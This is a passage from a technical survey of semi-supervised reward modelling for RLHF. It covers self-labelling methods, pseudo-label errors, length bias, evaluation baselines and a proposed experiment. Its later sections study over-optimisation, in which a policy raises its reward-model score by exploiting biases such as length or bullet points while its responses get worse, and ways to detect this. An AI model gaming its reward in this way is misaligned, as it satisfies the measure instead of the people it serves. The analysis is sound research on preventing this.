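They then used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs with the pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so they don't directly show which assistant people would prefer.

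ICM gets its information from the pretrained model, as its failure on another task shows. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They described the task only as judging which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM can bring out a concept such as helpfulness because the model learned it in pretraining, but the model had no basis for preferring poems that mention the sun. The same would apply to any user whose taste differs from what most text suggests, which is when a developer most needs human comparisons.

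A set of labels can also be consistent for the wrong reason. Suppose that labelling 100 pairs by helpfulness lets the model predict each label from the others with 85% confidence, while labelling them by length gives 95%. Leaving out α, the first set scores 100 × ln 0.85 = −16.3 and the second −5.1. The search would then choose the length labels, unless the wording of the task steered the model strongly towards helpfulness.

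*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) returns methods of this kind to a semi-supervised setting. A model fitted only to a small set of human labels will overfit, so the paper uses coherence as a regulariser. Among the ways of answering that fit the human labels, training should favour those that are most probable under the pretrained model. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best practical choice of regulariser because it has learned from the largest available sample of text. That makes it a good guide to common preferences but a poor one to unusual preferences.

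In the poem example, a few comparisons could be enough to fix this. Suppose that the pretrained model gives the rule "the better-written poem wins" 1,000 times the probability of "the poem about the sun wins", and that each rule predicts its own winner with 90% confidence. Each time the rules disagree and the person picks the sun poem, the odds shift by a factor of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 towards the sun rule. Four such choices shift them by 9⁴ = 6,561, which makes the sun rule more likely. The model could then label any number of unranked poems correctly, but only if it gave the sun rule some probability at the start.

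## Generating and ranking responses to bare prompts

To self-train on bare prompts, a developer has the policy generate several responses to each prompt and then must rank them. Any new information about which response is better has to come from the ranking method.

### West-of-N: ranking with the current reward model

In *West-of-N*, Pace and colleagues sample N responses to each prompt from the policy and rank them with the reward model they already have. They pair the best-scored response with the worst-scored, discard the rest, and train a new reward model on these pairs and the human comparisons together.

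Discarding the responses with middling scores makes the labels more reliable. Suppose that a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any difference in score is then error. If two scores differ by D, the higher-scoring response is better with probability Φ(D/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The scores of two random responses differ by 1.6 on average, and the highest and lowest of eight scores differ by 4.0. Averaging Φ(D/2) over the distribution of D gives 75% correct labels for random pairs and about 96% for the highest and lowest of eight.

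This works because the errors are random. Now suppose that the error is a liking for length, so that

score = quality + length

where length also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and has nothing to do with quality. The arithmetic is the same, so 96% of the labels are still correct. But length and quality now have equal roles in the score, so the winner is also the longer response in 96% of the pairs.

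A developer who checks only the accuracy of the labels can't tell the two cases apart, but the new reward model learns different things from them. No feature of the text predicts a random error, so the new model does best by learning quality alone and can become more accurate than the old one. When the error comes from length, the new model can predict it perfectly by adding length to quality, but this reproduces the old scores, which order only 75% of random pairs correctly. If the policy's eight responses are all equally good, the method pairs the longest with the shortest, and their lengths differ 2.5 times as much as those in a random pair.

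Pace and colleagues prove a guarantee for large N. If the reward model's predicted preference probabilities are always within ε of the true ones, the best-scored response is preferred to the worst-scored with probability at least 1 − 2ε. They assume that the policy can produce some pair on which everyone would agree. The error bound ε must also hold for every possible response, including the unusual ones that appear when many are sampled. At ε = 0.25, the guaranteed probability is only 0.5, which is no better than chance, and a strong length bias could easily cause larger errors on very long responses.

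### How much West-of-N gained

Pace and colleagues trained on half of the human comparisons in each of two public datasets and took only the prompts from the other half, with N = 64. For summaries of Reddit posts, they also compared ways of choosing the pairs. The last column shows how often the reward model's top choice among 64 responses beat a single response from the policy. A separate model trained on held-out human comparisons judged which response was better.

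| Training data | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate of best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling random pairs, which is plain self-training, made the reward model slightly worse. Only West-of-N's pairs of the highest- and lowest-ranked responses raised its accuracy. Pace and colleagues report that West-of-N helped at least as much as adding the other half of the human comparisons. It raised accuracy by up to 2.3 points. For comparison, they cite an earlier finding that doubling the human data raises accuracy by about one point.

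The West-of-N paper suggests that the method does so well because its pairs come from the policy, whereas the human comparisons are between responses that the policy would rarely write. This could explain the higher win rates, but not the higher accuracy, which was measured on the human comparisons. The new scoring model's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.5%, perhaps only because it caught up with the pairwise model that ranked the responses, which also had 72.5% accuracy.

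Repeating the procedure with responses from the newly trained policy produced a smaller gain in accuracy on human comparisons but improved the best of 64 responses. The method therefore seems to improve the ranking mainly among responses like the policy's own. It helped less where the first reward model was less accurate, which is a problem for a developer with few comparisons. Even half of the Reddit dataset contains about 32,000 comparisons.

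What the original comparisons lacked, and West-of-N supplies, is examples of what the policy writes in answer to new prompts.

### How far apart the two responses should be

A larger N gives cleaner labels but restricts which responses the reward model is trained on. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee (2026) shows that as N grows, the margins widen but the comparisons connect the range of responses less well. In the path-based theory of Qiu and colleagues, this would mean fewer chains of comparisons linking two middling responses. Pukdee recommends a large N when labels are the bottleneck and a small one when generating responses is. Pukdee also shows that best-against-worst pairs generally don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because both responses come from the same set of candidates. The fitted scores still approach a sensible target as N grows.

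*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) finds that policies train best when the rejected response scores about two standard deviations below the average, rather than being the worst available. It recommends using the highest-scoring of all n responses as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random ones as the rejected response. If scores follow a bell curve, however, the lowest of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so this method only loosely approximates the two-standard-deviation target. Whether the same choice suits reward models is an open question.

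### Spread Preference Annotation: the policy's own likelihoods

A developer can also do without a separate reward model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, first train a policy with DPO on about 2,000 comparisons. The policy then writes two responses to each new prompt, and the winner is the one with the higher value of

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_init(y | x)]

where π is the current policy, π_init is the policy before it saw any comparisons, and β is 0.1. The formula measures how much the comparisons have raised a response's probability.

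Suppose training raised a short answer's log-probability from −20 to −19 and a long answer's from −60 to −55. Their probabilities rose by factors of e¹ and e⁵, so the margin is 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4 in favour of the long answer, which corresponds to 60% confidence. Without the division by π_init, the short answer would rank higher because short texts are more probable. When Kim and colleagues compared four ways of labelling in one round of training, the one without π_init gave the smallest improvement.

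After labelling the pairs, Kim and colleagues train the policy on them with DPO and repeat the process with new prompts, using 58,000 in all over three rounds. Each round measures the margin relative to the policy that started the round, so every margin begins at zero and every label gives a gradient of 0.5, whether the policy already orders the pair confidently or rates the two responses almost equally. They apply label smoothing to the 10% of pairs with the lowest confidence to limit the damage from wrong labels.

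With Mistral-7B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.0% after DPO on the initial comparisons to 15.4% when the policy labelled pairs of its own responses. Zephyr, which was trained from the same base model on all the UltraFeedback labels, scored 11.8%. Labelling the pairs with PairRM, the small preference model that He and colleagues also tested, gave 11.9%. Kim and colleagues think the policy labels better because it is updated as its responses change, whereas PairRM stays fixed.

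The uncorrected win rate rose much more, from 7.7% to 21.1%, which suggests that the responses got longer. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the uncorrected rate rose by 9.5 points and the length-corrected rate by only 0.9. The formula may be partly responsible, because the expected log-ratio at each token is never negative for text that π writes. A longer response therefore tends to get a higher total even if it is no better. Kim and colleagues mention a concurrent method that uses a similar idea and focuses on controlling length.

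The new prompts extend the initial preferences to more topics but don't add new preferences. Two rounds of self-labelling raised the length-corrected win rate over DPO by 2.5 points with 0.8% of the labels and by 7.2 points with 10%. Lee and colleagues warn that repeated self-labelling may amplify errors. Kim and colleagues also started one experiment without any comparisons, dividing the probabilities of an instruction-tuned Mistral by those of its base model. The length-corrected win rate rose from 10.1% to 11.6%, so the policy could draw on preferences that Mistral's developer had built in during instruction tuning.

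The paper describes its initial labels as human, but they come from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the responses. GPT-4 models also judge AlpacaEval. The results therefore show how far the method can extend GPT-4's preferences from a small sample. They measure the quality of the policy's responses rather than how accurately it ranks pairs of responses.

### COPR: a scoring layer on the policy

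In *COPR*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) built the scoring model into the policy as an extra output layer. They designed the method for continual learning, in which a policy learns from a series of datasets without forgetting the earlier ones. While the policy learns from labelled comparisons, they train the layer to score responses, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The layer can then rank responses to later, unlabelled prompts.

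COPR turns the ranking into a target for the policy. With two responses, it gives the winner an advantage of +0.5 and the loser −0.5, and aims for probabilities proportional to

π_old(y | x) × e^(advantage / β)

where π_old is the policy before the current dataset. The advantages depend only on the order of the scores. A pair with a margin of 0.01 therefore gets the same target as one with a margin of 5, so COPR treats near-ties as clear wins.

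Zhang and colleagues tested this on questions and answers from 18 subject areas, split into three groups that the policy learned in turn. They measured the results with SteamSHP, a preference model that scores responses between 0 and 1.

| Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.897 |
| All but one later group | 0.902 |
| First group only | 0.887 |

Hiding the labels apparently made little difference. But there was no control without the unlabelled groups, so the policy might have scored nearly as well if they had been left out. The difference of 0.005 in favour of hiding some labels is too small to interpret without repeated runs. SteamSHP had already learned from the labels of all 18 areas, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how accurately the new layer ranked the hidden pairs.

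The test used the dataset's own responses, so its data was unranked pairs rather than the unlabelled prompts the paper describes. The only preferences available for the later areas were those the layer had learned from the first, so it could not learn any differences in how, for example, cooks and physicists judge answers.

### Agreement among sampled answers

When a prompt has a definite answer, as a mathematics problem does, a developer can rank responses by whether they agree. The policy attempts the problem many times, the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, and responses that give that answer rank above the rest. Correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones, so this ranking uses knowledge that human comparisons may not contain.

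More samples help only if the right answer is already the policy's most common one. Suppose the policy gives one of two answers to a problem and is right 60% of the time. The majority answer is right 79% of the time with 15 attempts and 95% of the time with 63. If the policy is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer is right 21% of the time with 15 attempts and 5% with 63. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so the method is least reliable on the problems where the policy most needs to improve.

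When a model trains on a wrong majority answer, it gives that answer more often, so the answer wins the next vote by a larger margin. This is another form of confirmation bias. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a clear example, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Almost none of the majority answers were right. During training, the share of attempts that agreed with the majority approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

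Some rewards can still be right when the majority answer is wrong, and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) measures the accuracy of the majority answers and of the individual rewards separately. Suppose that four of ten attempts give the same wrong answer, three give the right one and three give other wrong answers. The last three correctly get no reward, so 30% of the rewards are right. These correct rewards help a reward model little, because all twelve pairs that compare the popular wrong answer with the right one have the wrong label.

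*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation for why training can succeed despite such errors. It examines whether the errors across whole batches of prompts have a component in common. Errors that push the policy in unrelated directions can largely cancel, whereas a shared component accumulates. Random errors and length bias differed in the same way in West-of-N.

*RESTRAIN* (2025) gives less weight to prompts on which the answers disagree. If agreement falls below a threshold, it penalises all the answers equally. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several other safeguards but points out that the reward still depends on the model's own answers, and that consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness".

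Most prompts to a chat assistant have no definite answer to vote on, but the question of which of two responses is better does have one. *ConsistRM* (2026) has a generative reward model judge the same pair of responses several times, combines these verdicts with the model's labels from earlier in training, and rewards verdicts that match the result. This can remove randomness but not bias. If a bias towards length makes the model choose the longer response 70% of the time, a majority of 15 verdicts chooses it 95% of the time.

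When the right answer to a prompt is already known, developers can check responses against it instead of taking a vote. For Seed1.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, the developers sampled several responses to each prompt with a known answer and had existing models check them. The answers supply the new information, so these aren't quite bare prompts. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) advises against the easier approach of inserting mistakes into good responses. According to the studies it cites, a reward model trained on pairs of original and altered responses often learns to recognise the editing rather than the error.

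### AI judges

A stronger language model can rank responses to any prompt, which adds preferences that the original comparisons may have lacked. Those preferences come from the stronger model's training, including any human feedback its developer collected. The bare prompts only determine which of that model's preferences the rankings reflect.

The quality of these labels depends on the judge and the task. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) replaced the human labels on a large set of user comparisons from Arena with verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash, which matched the original labels 68.1% of the time. People disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them, so this isn't necessarily a poor result.

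If the mismatches were random flips of otherwise correct labels, the signal from a weak preference would shrink to 2 × 0.681 − 1 = 0.362 of its usual size. A developer would then need about 1 / 0.362², or 7.6, AI labels to learn as much as from one human label. At a few cents or less per AI label, that would still be much cheaper than expert labelling. But more AI labels would not correct consistent differences between the judge's preferences and people's.

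Pace and colleagues used an AI judge, PaLM 2, as a baseline for West-of-N. Adding the judge's labels to the human comparisons helped less than adding West-of-N pairs. When they trained a reward model on the judge's labels alone and then applied West-of-N to it, it did about as well as when they started from human comparisons. GPT-4 rated the results from the judge's labels particularly highly on two of the datasets, which Pace and colleagues say could reflect a bias in the evaluation.

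### Choosing which prompts to send to a labeller

Developers with a small labelling budget can also use bare prompts to generate responses and then choose which ones to have labelled. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, started with 16,800 prompts and had a Llama-2 7B policy write four responses to each. They had GPT, in place of a human expert, score a small selection of the responses from 0 to 5. They trained an evaluation model on those scores and used it to score the remaining responses, then paired the best and worst response to each prompt for DPO.

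The selection method aims to leave no example far from its nearest selected neighbour. Suppose four prompts have embeddings at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, and the developer can label only two. Starting from 0, the method next picks 10, the furthest point. Two random picks would miss that prompt half the time. The method covers unusual requests well, but it may use labels on requests that hardly anyone makes.

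The table shows how much the policy's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed from 43.1% before DPO.

| Responses scored by GPT | Random selection | Spread over prompts and responses | Spread over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.83 | −0.04 | −0.90 |
| 1,200 | +0.62 | +1.02 | +0.79 |
| 1,700 | +1.00 | +1.38 | +1.26 |
| 4,800 | +1.20 | +1.54 | +1.54 |

The selection strategies usually beat random selection, but by no more than 0.4 points once the budget reached 1,200, while the standard deviation between runs was mostly around 0.5. The smallest budget was 400 scores, but Chen and colleagues set aside 300 of them for validation, which left only 100. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which is closer to a test of preferences, the differences between random selection and the other strategies were within the variation between runs.

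Training the evaluation model mattered more than choosing its examples. Trained on about 1,700 scores, it labelled about 15,000 pairs, and the resulting policy gained over a point on both tests. A policy trained with DPO directly on the same scores gained less than 0.1 points. More scores didn't always help, though. With random selection, the gain on AlpacaEval peaked at 1.42 points with 1,200 scores and fell to 0.86 with 4,800, even though the evaluation model kept getting more accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise in a weaker evaluation model protects the policy from over-optimisation, but the decline is also within the variation between runs.

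Another approach is to choose the comparisons that would teach the reward model most. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) adapts methods from the statistical design of experiments to the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model has one feature, the information that a comparison gives about its weight is

p(1 − p) × (difference in the feature)²

where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. For the same difference in the feature, a pair at 50% is worth about five times as much as one at 95%. The best pairs for a human labeller are therefore uncertain ones, which are the worst pairs for the reward model to label itself. A developer could sensibly split the responses to bare prompts between the two, sending near-ties to people and keeping the extremes for pseudo-labels.

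The evidence that such selection helps is mixed. *ActiveDPO* (2025) uses the language model's gradients to find uncertain pairs and reports consistent gains. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds little or no benefit over random selection when a modern model generates the responses during DPO, and this result held with several judges. The paper tested only one selection strategy and no models with 70 billion parameters or more. It attributes the result partly to the models' extensive pre-training, which leaves less for a well-chosen comparison to add. A random sample of prompts is therefore a reasonable default, and it also matches the mix of requests that users send.

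## How unlabelled data can worsen the ordering, and how to test for it

A random sample of user prompts costs almost nothing, but training on it can make a reward model order responses worse than if it had been trained on the human comparisons alone. The model may extend a shortcut to new prompts, apply preferences where they don't hold, or treat divided opinion as unanimous. Any of the methods described so far can produce these faults, and optimising a policy against the reward model makes them more harmful.

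### Scores that ignore the prompt

Any part of a score that depends only on the prompt cancels from every margin, but a part that depends only on the response remains. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that reward models come to rely on this response-only part because most comparisons contain two responses that appear nowhere else in the data. A reward model can therefore reduce its loss by learning what winning responses look like, without using the prompts.

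Swapping the prompts in two of the datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, left the score margins between responses centred on their original values. This matters most when the prompt should reverse the preference, for example when a user asks for a one-sentence answer and the model still ranks the full explanation first.

To measure the problem, Mao and colleagues split each margin m(x) into a prompt-free part t, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part, m(x) − t. They choose t so that

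average of σ(m(x) − t) = 1/2

where the average runs over prompts that could plausibly have produced the two responses. Without the prompt-free part, the model then favours neither response on average. Suppose that a detailed answer beats a brief one by 3 when the prompt is "explain compound interest" and by 1 when it is "explain compound interest in one sentence". If both prompts are equally plausible, t is 2 and the prompt-related parts are +1 and −1. The model noticed the request for brevity, but not strongly enough to change the ordering.

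The calculation draws prompts at random and weights each by the probability of these responses given that prompt. The prompts could come from a log of bare prompts, so bare prompts can help detect a shortcut even when they can't correct it.

Self-training tends to strengthen the shortcut, because on unfamiliar topics the model has learned least about how the prompt should affect the ranking. Suppose the prompt-free and prompt-related parts of the margin are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and have equal standard deviations on familiar topics. The pseudo-label then agrees with the prompt-free part on 75% of familiar pairs. If the prompt-related part's standard deviation is only a fifth of the prompt-free part's on new topics, agreement there rises to 94%. Keeping only pairs above a confidence threshold raises both percentages.

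The damage depends on the task. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) raised the degree of misleading correlation in synthetic training data from 10% to 90%. The trained models often, but not always, got worse, and two preference-based methods remained relatively robust on mathematics.

### Ways to remove a shortcut

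At each training step, Mao and colleagues skip the comparisons with the largest prompt-free margins and return them to the pool for later use. They report better generalisation and better policies than strong baselines achieve. A developer could filter pseudo-labels in the same way, dropping pairs that have the same clear winner under any prompt. But some responses, such as abusive or garbled ones, are worse whatever the prompt, and the filter would also drop pairs that correctly rank them lower.

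Ties offer another remedy. If people are indifferent between two responses that differ in length, the reward model should give them a margin of zero, and training can count the tie as half a win for each. Suppose that the longer response won 8 of 10 comparisons. Adding 20 ties with the same difference in length lowers its estimated chance of winning from 80% to

(8 + 10) / (10 + 20) = 60%

Low-density methods would push those same pairs away from zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reports an earlier finding by Moya and colleagues that training on ties reduces reliance on misleading features overall. The paper's own method chooses the most useful ties from a fixed pool.

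A developer could also make ties from prompts alone by pairing each prompt with two responses written for a different question. Neither response answers the prompt, so people should have little reason to prefer the longer one, and the developer could label the pair a tie without collecting a human comparison. However, a flexible reward model might learn only that irrelevant responses tie, and still score longer responses higher when they are relevant.

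*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* changes the embedding instead. It separates features that should determine the reward from features such as length and flattery, and computes the score only from the first group. A second output layer learns to predict the reward from the unwanted features, and training adjusts those features to make its predictions inaccurate. The paper reports more robust reward models on mathematics and dialogue.

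Removing a bias can also remove something people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two length corrections from earlier work, one that balances the training data and one that scores length separately. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. The paper's main argument is that correcting one bias can make a policy exploit another. For example, if a reward model gives higher scores to both long answers and bullet points, a policy can still raise its score by adding bullet points after length is corrected for.

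### Preferences that don't carry over

The clearest evidence that unsuitable unlabelled data can do harm comes from image classification. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise six kinds of animal from 400 labelled pictures of each. They added unlabelled pictures from four classes and varied how many of those classes were among the six animals. When too few were among the six, adding the unlabelled pictures could make the network less accurate than training on the labelled pictures alone. The researchers did not retune the methods for each mixture, and they note that doing so might have narrowed the gap.

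When preferences learned in one domain don't hold in another, the failure can be harder to notice than a mismatch between image classes. A picture of a lorry has no correct label among six animals, but any pair of responses can be labelled "first better" or "second better". The reward model can therefore label pairs from an unfamiliar domain confidently and get most of them backwards without any label looking wrong.

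The drop in PairRM's score on harder chat questions may be an example of this, because PairRM had been trained on other data before He and colleagues used it to label pairs from the 990,000 in OpenHermesPreferences. A length bias could also explain the drop.

Some standards do carry over between subjects. In MemReward, Luo and colleagues trained the graph network on question-answering labels alone and used its predicted rewards to train a policy on mathematics. The policy's average rose from 77.36 to 80.79. With the subjects swapped, the question-answering average rose from 73.95 to 76.80. Standards of correctness are much the same in both subjects, while standards for tone and length differ more. These runs also had no control with random rewards, which had accounted for much of MemReward's gain on the smaller model.

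The risk also depends on how the method uses the data. GRAM's first stage assigns no labels that could be wrong, so it still gained from pairs unrelated to the task, though less than from pairs that matched it. Before pseudo-labelling, a developer can find unfamiliar prompts with the classifier used to estimate weights for reweighting, and send some of them to a human labeller.

### When people disagree

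Treating a divided opinion as unanimous can do harm even if the majority's choice still ranks first. A reward model adds up many preferences, and exaggerating one can change how it weighs against another.

Suppose people prefer a friendly opening in 8 of 10 comparisons and a complete answer in 9 of 10. The margins are ln 4 = 1.386 and ln 9 = 2.197. When one response is friendly but incomplete and the other is complete but plain, the complete one wins by 0.811. The developer then self-trains the reward model on 1,000 unranked pairs that differ only in friendliness. The margin for friendliness grows to 6.22, as in the example where confidence rose to 99.8%. The friendly but incomplete response now wins by 4.03, although no human judgement has changed.

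If the developer also had 1,000 pairs that differed only in completeness, that margin would grow to ln 1,009 = 6.92 and the original ordering would remain. The result therefore depends on which differences are common in the unlabelled data.

Smoothing can override a minority in another way. Suppose a user who likes short answers asks an ordinary question, and the four most similar judged prompts came from three people who like long answers and one who likes short ones. Their preferences for length are +1, +1, +1 and −1. With equal weights, the average is +0.5, so the model ranks the long response first for this user. More prompts from the majority would make this more likely.

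Evidence on minority preferences is scarce. The main results for SSRM, GRAM, SSPO and MemReward are averages that don't distinguish between groups of people. In the closest test, Wen and colleagues failed to recover a preference for poems about the sun, but they made up that preference and did not survey real people.

Self-training did make Gemma's probabilities match its accuracy better. But a model's probabilities can match its accuracy on average while being too high for one group's preferences and too low for another's. Checking for this requires several judgements of each pair, with a record of who made them. A test set that keeps only the majority's choice can't reveal the problem, because ignoring the minority never lowers the score.

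When the reward model is given the user's identity, it can fit separate preferences for each person, as Xu and colleagues do. Otherwise, the developer can exclude from the pseudo-labelled set any pairs on which labellers disagreed, and train on the recorded proportions of their votes.

### Optimising a policy against the reward model

Training moves a policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, so it exposes the model's mistakes more often than ordinary test pairs do. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

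Take the earlier reward model whose score is quality plus length, both independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that people actually value a response at

quality − 0.4 × length²

where length is measured from the usual length, so people dislike both very short and very long responses. A single response has an average value of −0.4. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 raises the average to about 0.4, because the choice favours quality. Choosing from 256 lowers it to about 0.2, since the winner is now usually far too long.

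Pseudo-labels make this worse by widening margins. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the initial policy, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(m/β), where m is the reward margin between them. If β is 1, a length margin of 1.386 multiplies the odds of the longer response over the shorter one by 4. After self-training, the margin is 6.22 and the factor is 504. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an earlier finding that RLHF, even without pseudo-labels, greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the comparisons.

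Wang and colleagues looked for over-optimisation by having each reward model choose the best of up to 244 responses. They measured the strength of the selection as

ln k − (k − 1) / k

where k is the number of responses, and rated the choices with a separate reward model trained on other preference data. For the baselines, these ratings began to fall when the measure passed 3, which corresponds to about 54 responses. GRAM reduced the problem, so learning from unranked pairs doesn't have to make a reward model easier to exploit. However, GRAM also uses label smoothing, which limits its margins, and no person rated the responses.

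Unlabelled responses can also help detect when a policy exploits the reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to compress each response into features that keep only what predicts preference. It then measures how far a response lies from the average response of the policy before RLHF, relative to the normal spread of those features. Responses that exploited the reward model were much further from that average than normal ones. The pre-RLHF responses need no preference labels, so a developer could monitor a policy this way and send outlying responses to people for review. GPT-4 decided which responses counted as exploitative, so the test may miss faults that GPT-4 shares.

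### Fair baselines

A gain from unlabelled data is convincing only when it is measured against a strong baseline. Oliver and colleagues showed how much this matters by using the same network and 1,000 tuning trials for each of several semi-supervised methods and for a baseline trained only on the labelled data.

One of the methods, the Π-Model, penalises a network when its predictions differ between altered copies of an image. An earlier paper had reported that the Π-Model cut the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 34.85% to 12.36% with 4,000 labels. In the new comparison, the error fell from 20.26% to 16.37%. The gain was 3.9 points instead of 22.5, largely because the new baseline was better. The networks also differed, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable.

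The choice of model can matter as much as the unlabelled data. A larger network with strong regularisation, trained on the labels alone, had an error of 13.4%, close to the 13.13% of the best semi-supervised method on the smaller network. Pretraining the smaller network on ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, gave an error of 12.09%. When Oliver and colleagues removed the ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10, the error rose only to 12.91%. Pretraining failed on photographs of house numbers, which look little like ImageNet pictures.

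For reward models, the equivalent baseline is to train first on a public collection of comparisons and then on the developer's own. Anyone who can do this should do it before using unlabelled prompts, and an experiment without this baseline may overstate how much the prompts help.

The apparent gain also depends on the amount of labelled data. He et al. used a sixteenth of the labels for Llama, partly because training on a quarter left little room for improvement. This is a reasonable way to study scarce labels, but it means they measured the large gain in a setting chosen partly to make one possible.

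Tuning needs labels too. Papers often hide most of the training labels but keep a large labelled validation set, which a developer with few labels would not have. In one standard image benchmark, 1,000 training labels come with about 7,000 for validation. To be 95% sure of measuring accuracy to within one point, a general bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires

ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 18,444

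validation examples. Comparing two models on the same examples takes fewer, because much of the random error is common to both. Even so, when Oliver and colleagues used validation sets a tenth the size of the training set, they couldn't reliably tell the methods apart.

### What the main studies tested

The table compares five studies on the features that matter most for a developer who has few comparisons and many bare prompts.

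| Study | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Same source as the labelled data? | Starting model already trained on preferences? | Tested on human preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRM (He and colleagues) | 43,750 or 175,000 comparisons; none for PairRM | Unranked pairs | Yes, except for PairRM | Yes | No: RewardBench and GPT-4 |
| GRAM (Wang and colleagues) | 400,000 comparisons; 5,000 in a test on summaries | Unranked pairs | Yes in the main test | Yes | Partly: summaries |
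| SSPO (Lee and colleagues) | 611 or 6,113 comparisons | 20,786 single responses | No | Llama yes, Mistral unclear | No: GPT-4 |
| MemReward (Luo and colleagues) | 1,108 queries with answers; 150 comparisons in one test | Queries without answers; unranked pairs in one test | Yes | Yes | Once: 450 conversations |
| West-of-N (Pace and colleagues) | About 32,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries | Bare prompts | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

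Google and Meta both used human feedback to make the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama. He and colleagues describe the Gemma and Llama models they started from as not tuned on preference datasets, which may be true of the datasets in their mixture. The Qwen models in MemReward also went through preference training. In these studies, "few labels" therefore means few additional labels, and unlabelled text may have brought out preferences the model already had.

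SSPO comes closest to a developer's situation in its number of comparisons and its separate source of unlabelled text. But Lee and colleagues started from models that had already been trained on UltraChat, the dataset that supplied the single responses. GPT-4 supplied both the preference labels and the final verdicts, so the main experiment involved no human preferences.

Of the five papers, only West-of-N uses bare prompts and runs its main test on human comparisons. Its prompts came from the other half of the labelled dataset, so it tests the effect of adding more prompts of the same kind. None of the five compares relevant bare prompts with the same number of unrelated ones.

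### An experiment to isolate bare prompts

Such a comparison would be simple to set up. Suppose a developer has 1,000 human comparisons on everyday chat and wants a reward model for a product whose users also ask about law and code. Every version of the reward model starts from the same language model and gets the same 1,000 comparisons, so the versions differ only in what the developer adds.

| Version | Added data |
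|---|---|
| Comparisons only | No new prompts |
| Relevant prompts | 20,000 bare prompts from the product's users |
| Unrelated prompts | 20,000 bare prompts of similar length from elsewhere |
| More human labels | Human comparisons that cost as much as the relevant prompts |

The same policy writes the responses for both sets of bare prompts, and the current reward model ranks them. A stronger AI judge would add its own preferences, making the effect of the prompts hard to isolate. If both sets improve the ordering equally, the gain probably comes from extra training on the task or from the policy's responses. A larger gain from the relevant prompts would show that their content matters.

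All four versions should get the same number of training updates. If the baseline reached that number by repeating its 1,000 comparisons many times, it would overfit and be unfairly weak. The developer can avoid this by generating and ranking extra responses to the 1,000 prompts labellers have already seen, so that the baseline lacks only the new prompts. The version with more human labels should likewise get extra responses to its own prompts. It would also help to train a version on the 1,000 comparisons alone, stopping at its best point, in case the extra responses do harm.

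If generating and ranking the responses to the relevant prompts costs $1,000, an equal budget for human labels would buy 33 to 100 comparisons at the expert prices that Lee and colleagues report, and many more casual ones. Training further versions of the reward model with 100, 300 and 1,000 extra comparisons would show how many it takes to match the effect of the unlabelled prompts. The number of unlabelled prompts should also vary, because in the image experiments by Oliver and colleagues, the benefit levelled off at about 80,000 unlabelled examples, and two methods, including pseudo-labelling, seemed to get slightly worse as the number grew.

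Each version should get the same number of tuning trials, and the validation comparisons should come from the original 1,000. If the developer sets aside 200 and accuracy is about 70%, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so it makes sense to try only a few settings. Repeating the experiment with several random draws of the 1,000 comparisons would show how much the result depends on which ones the labellers judged.

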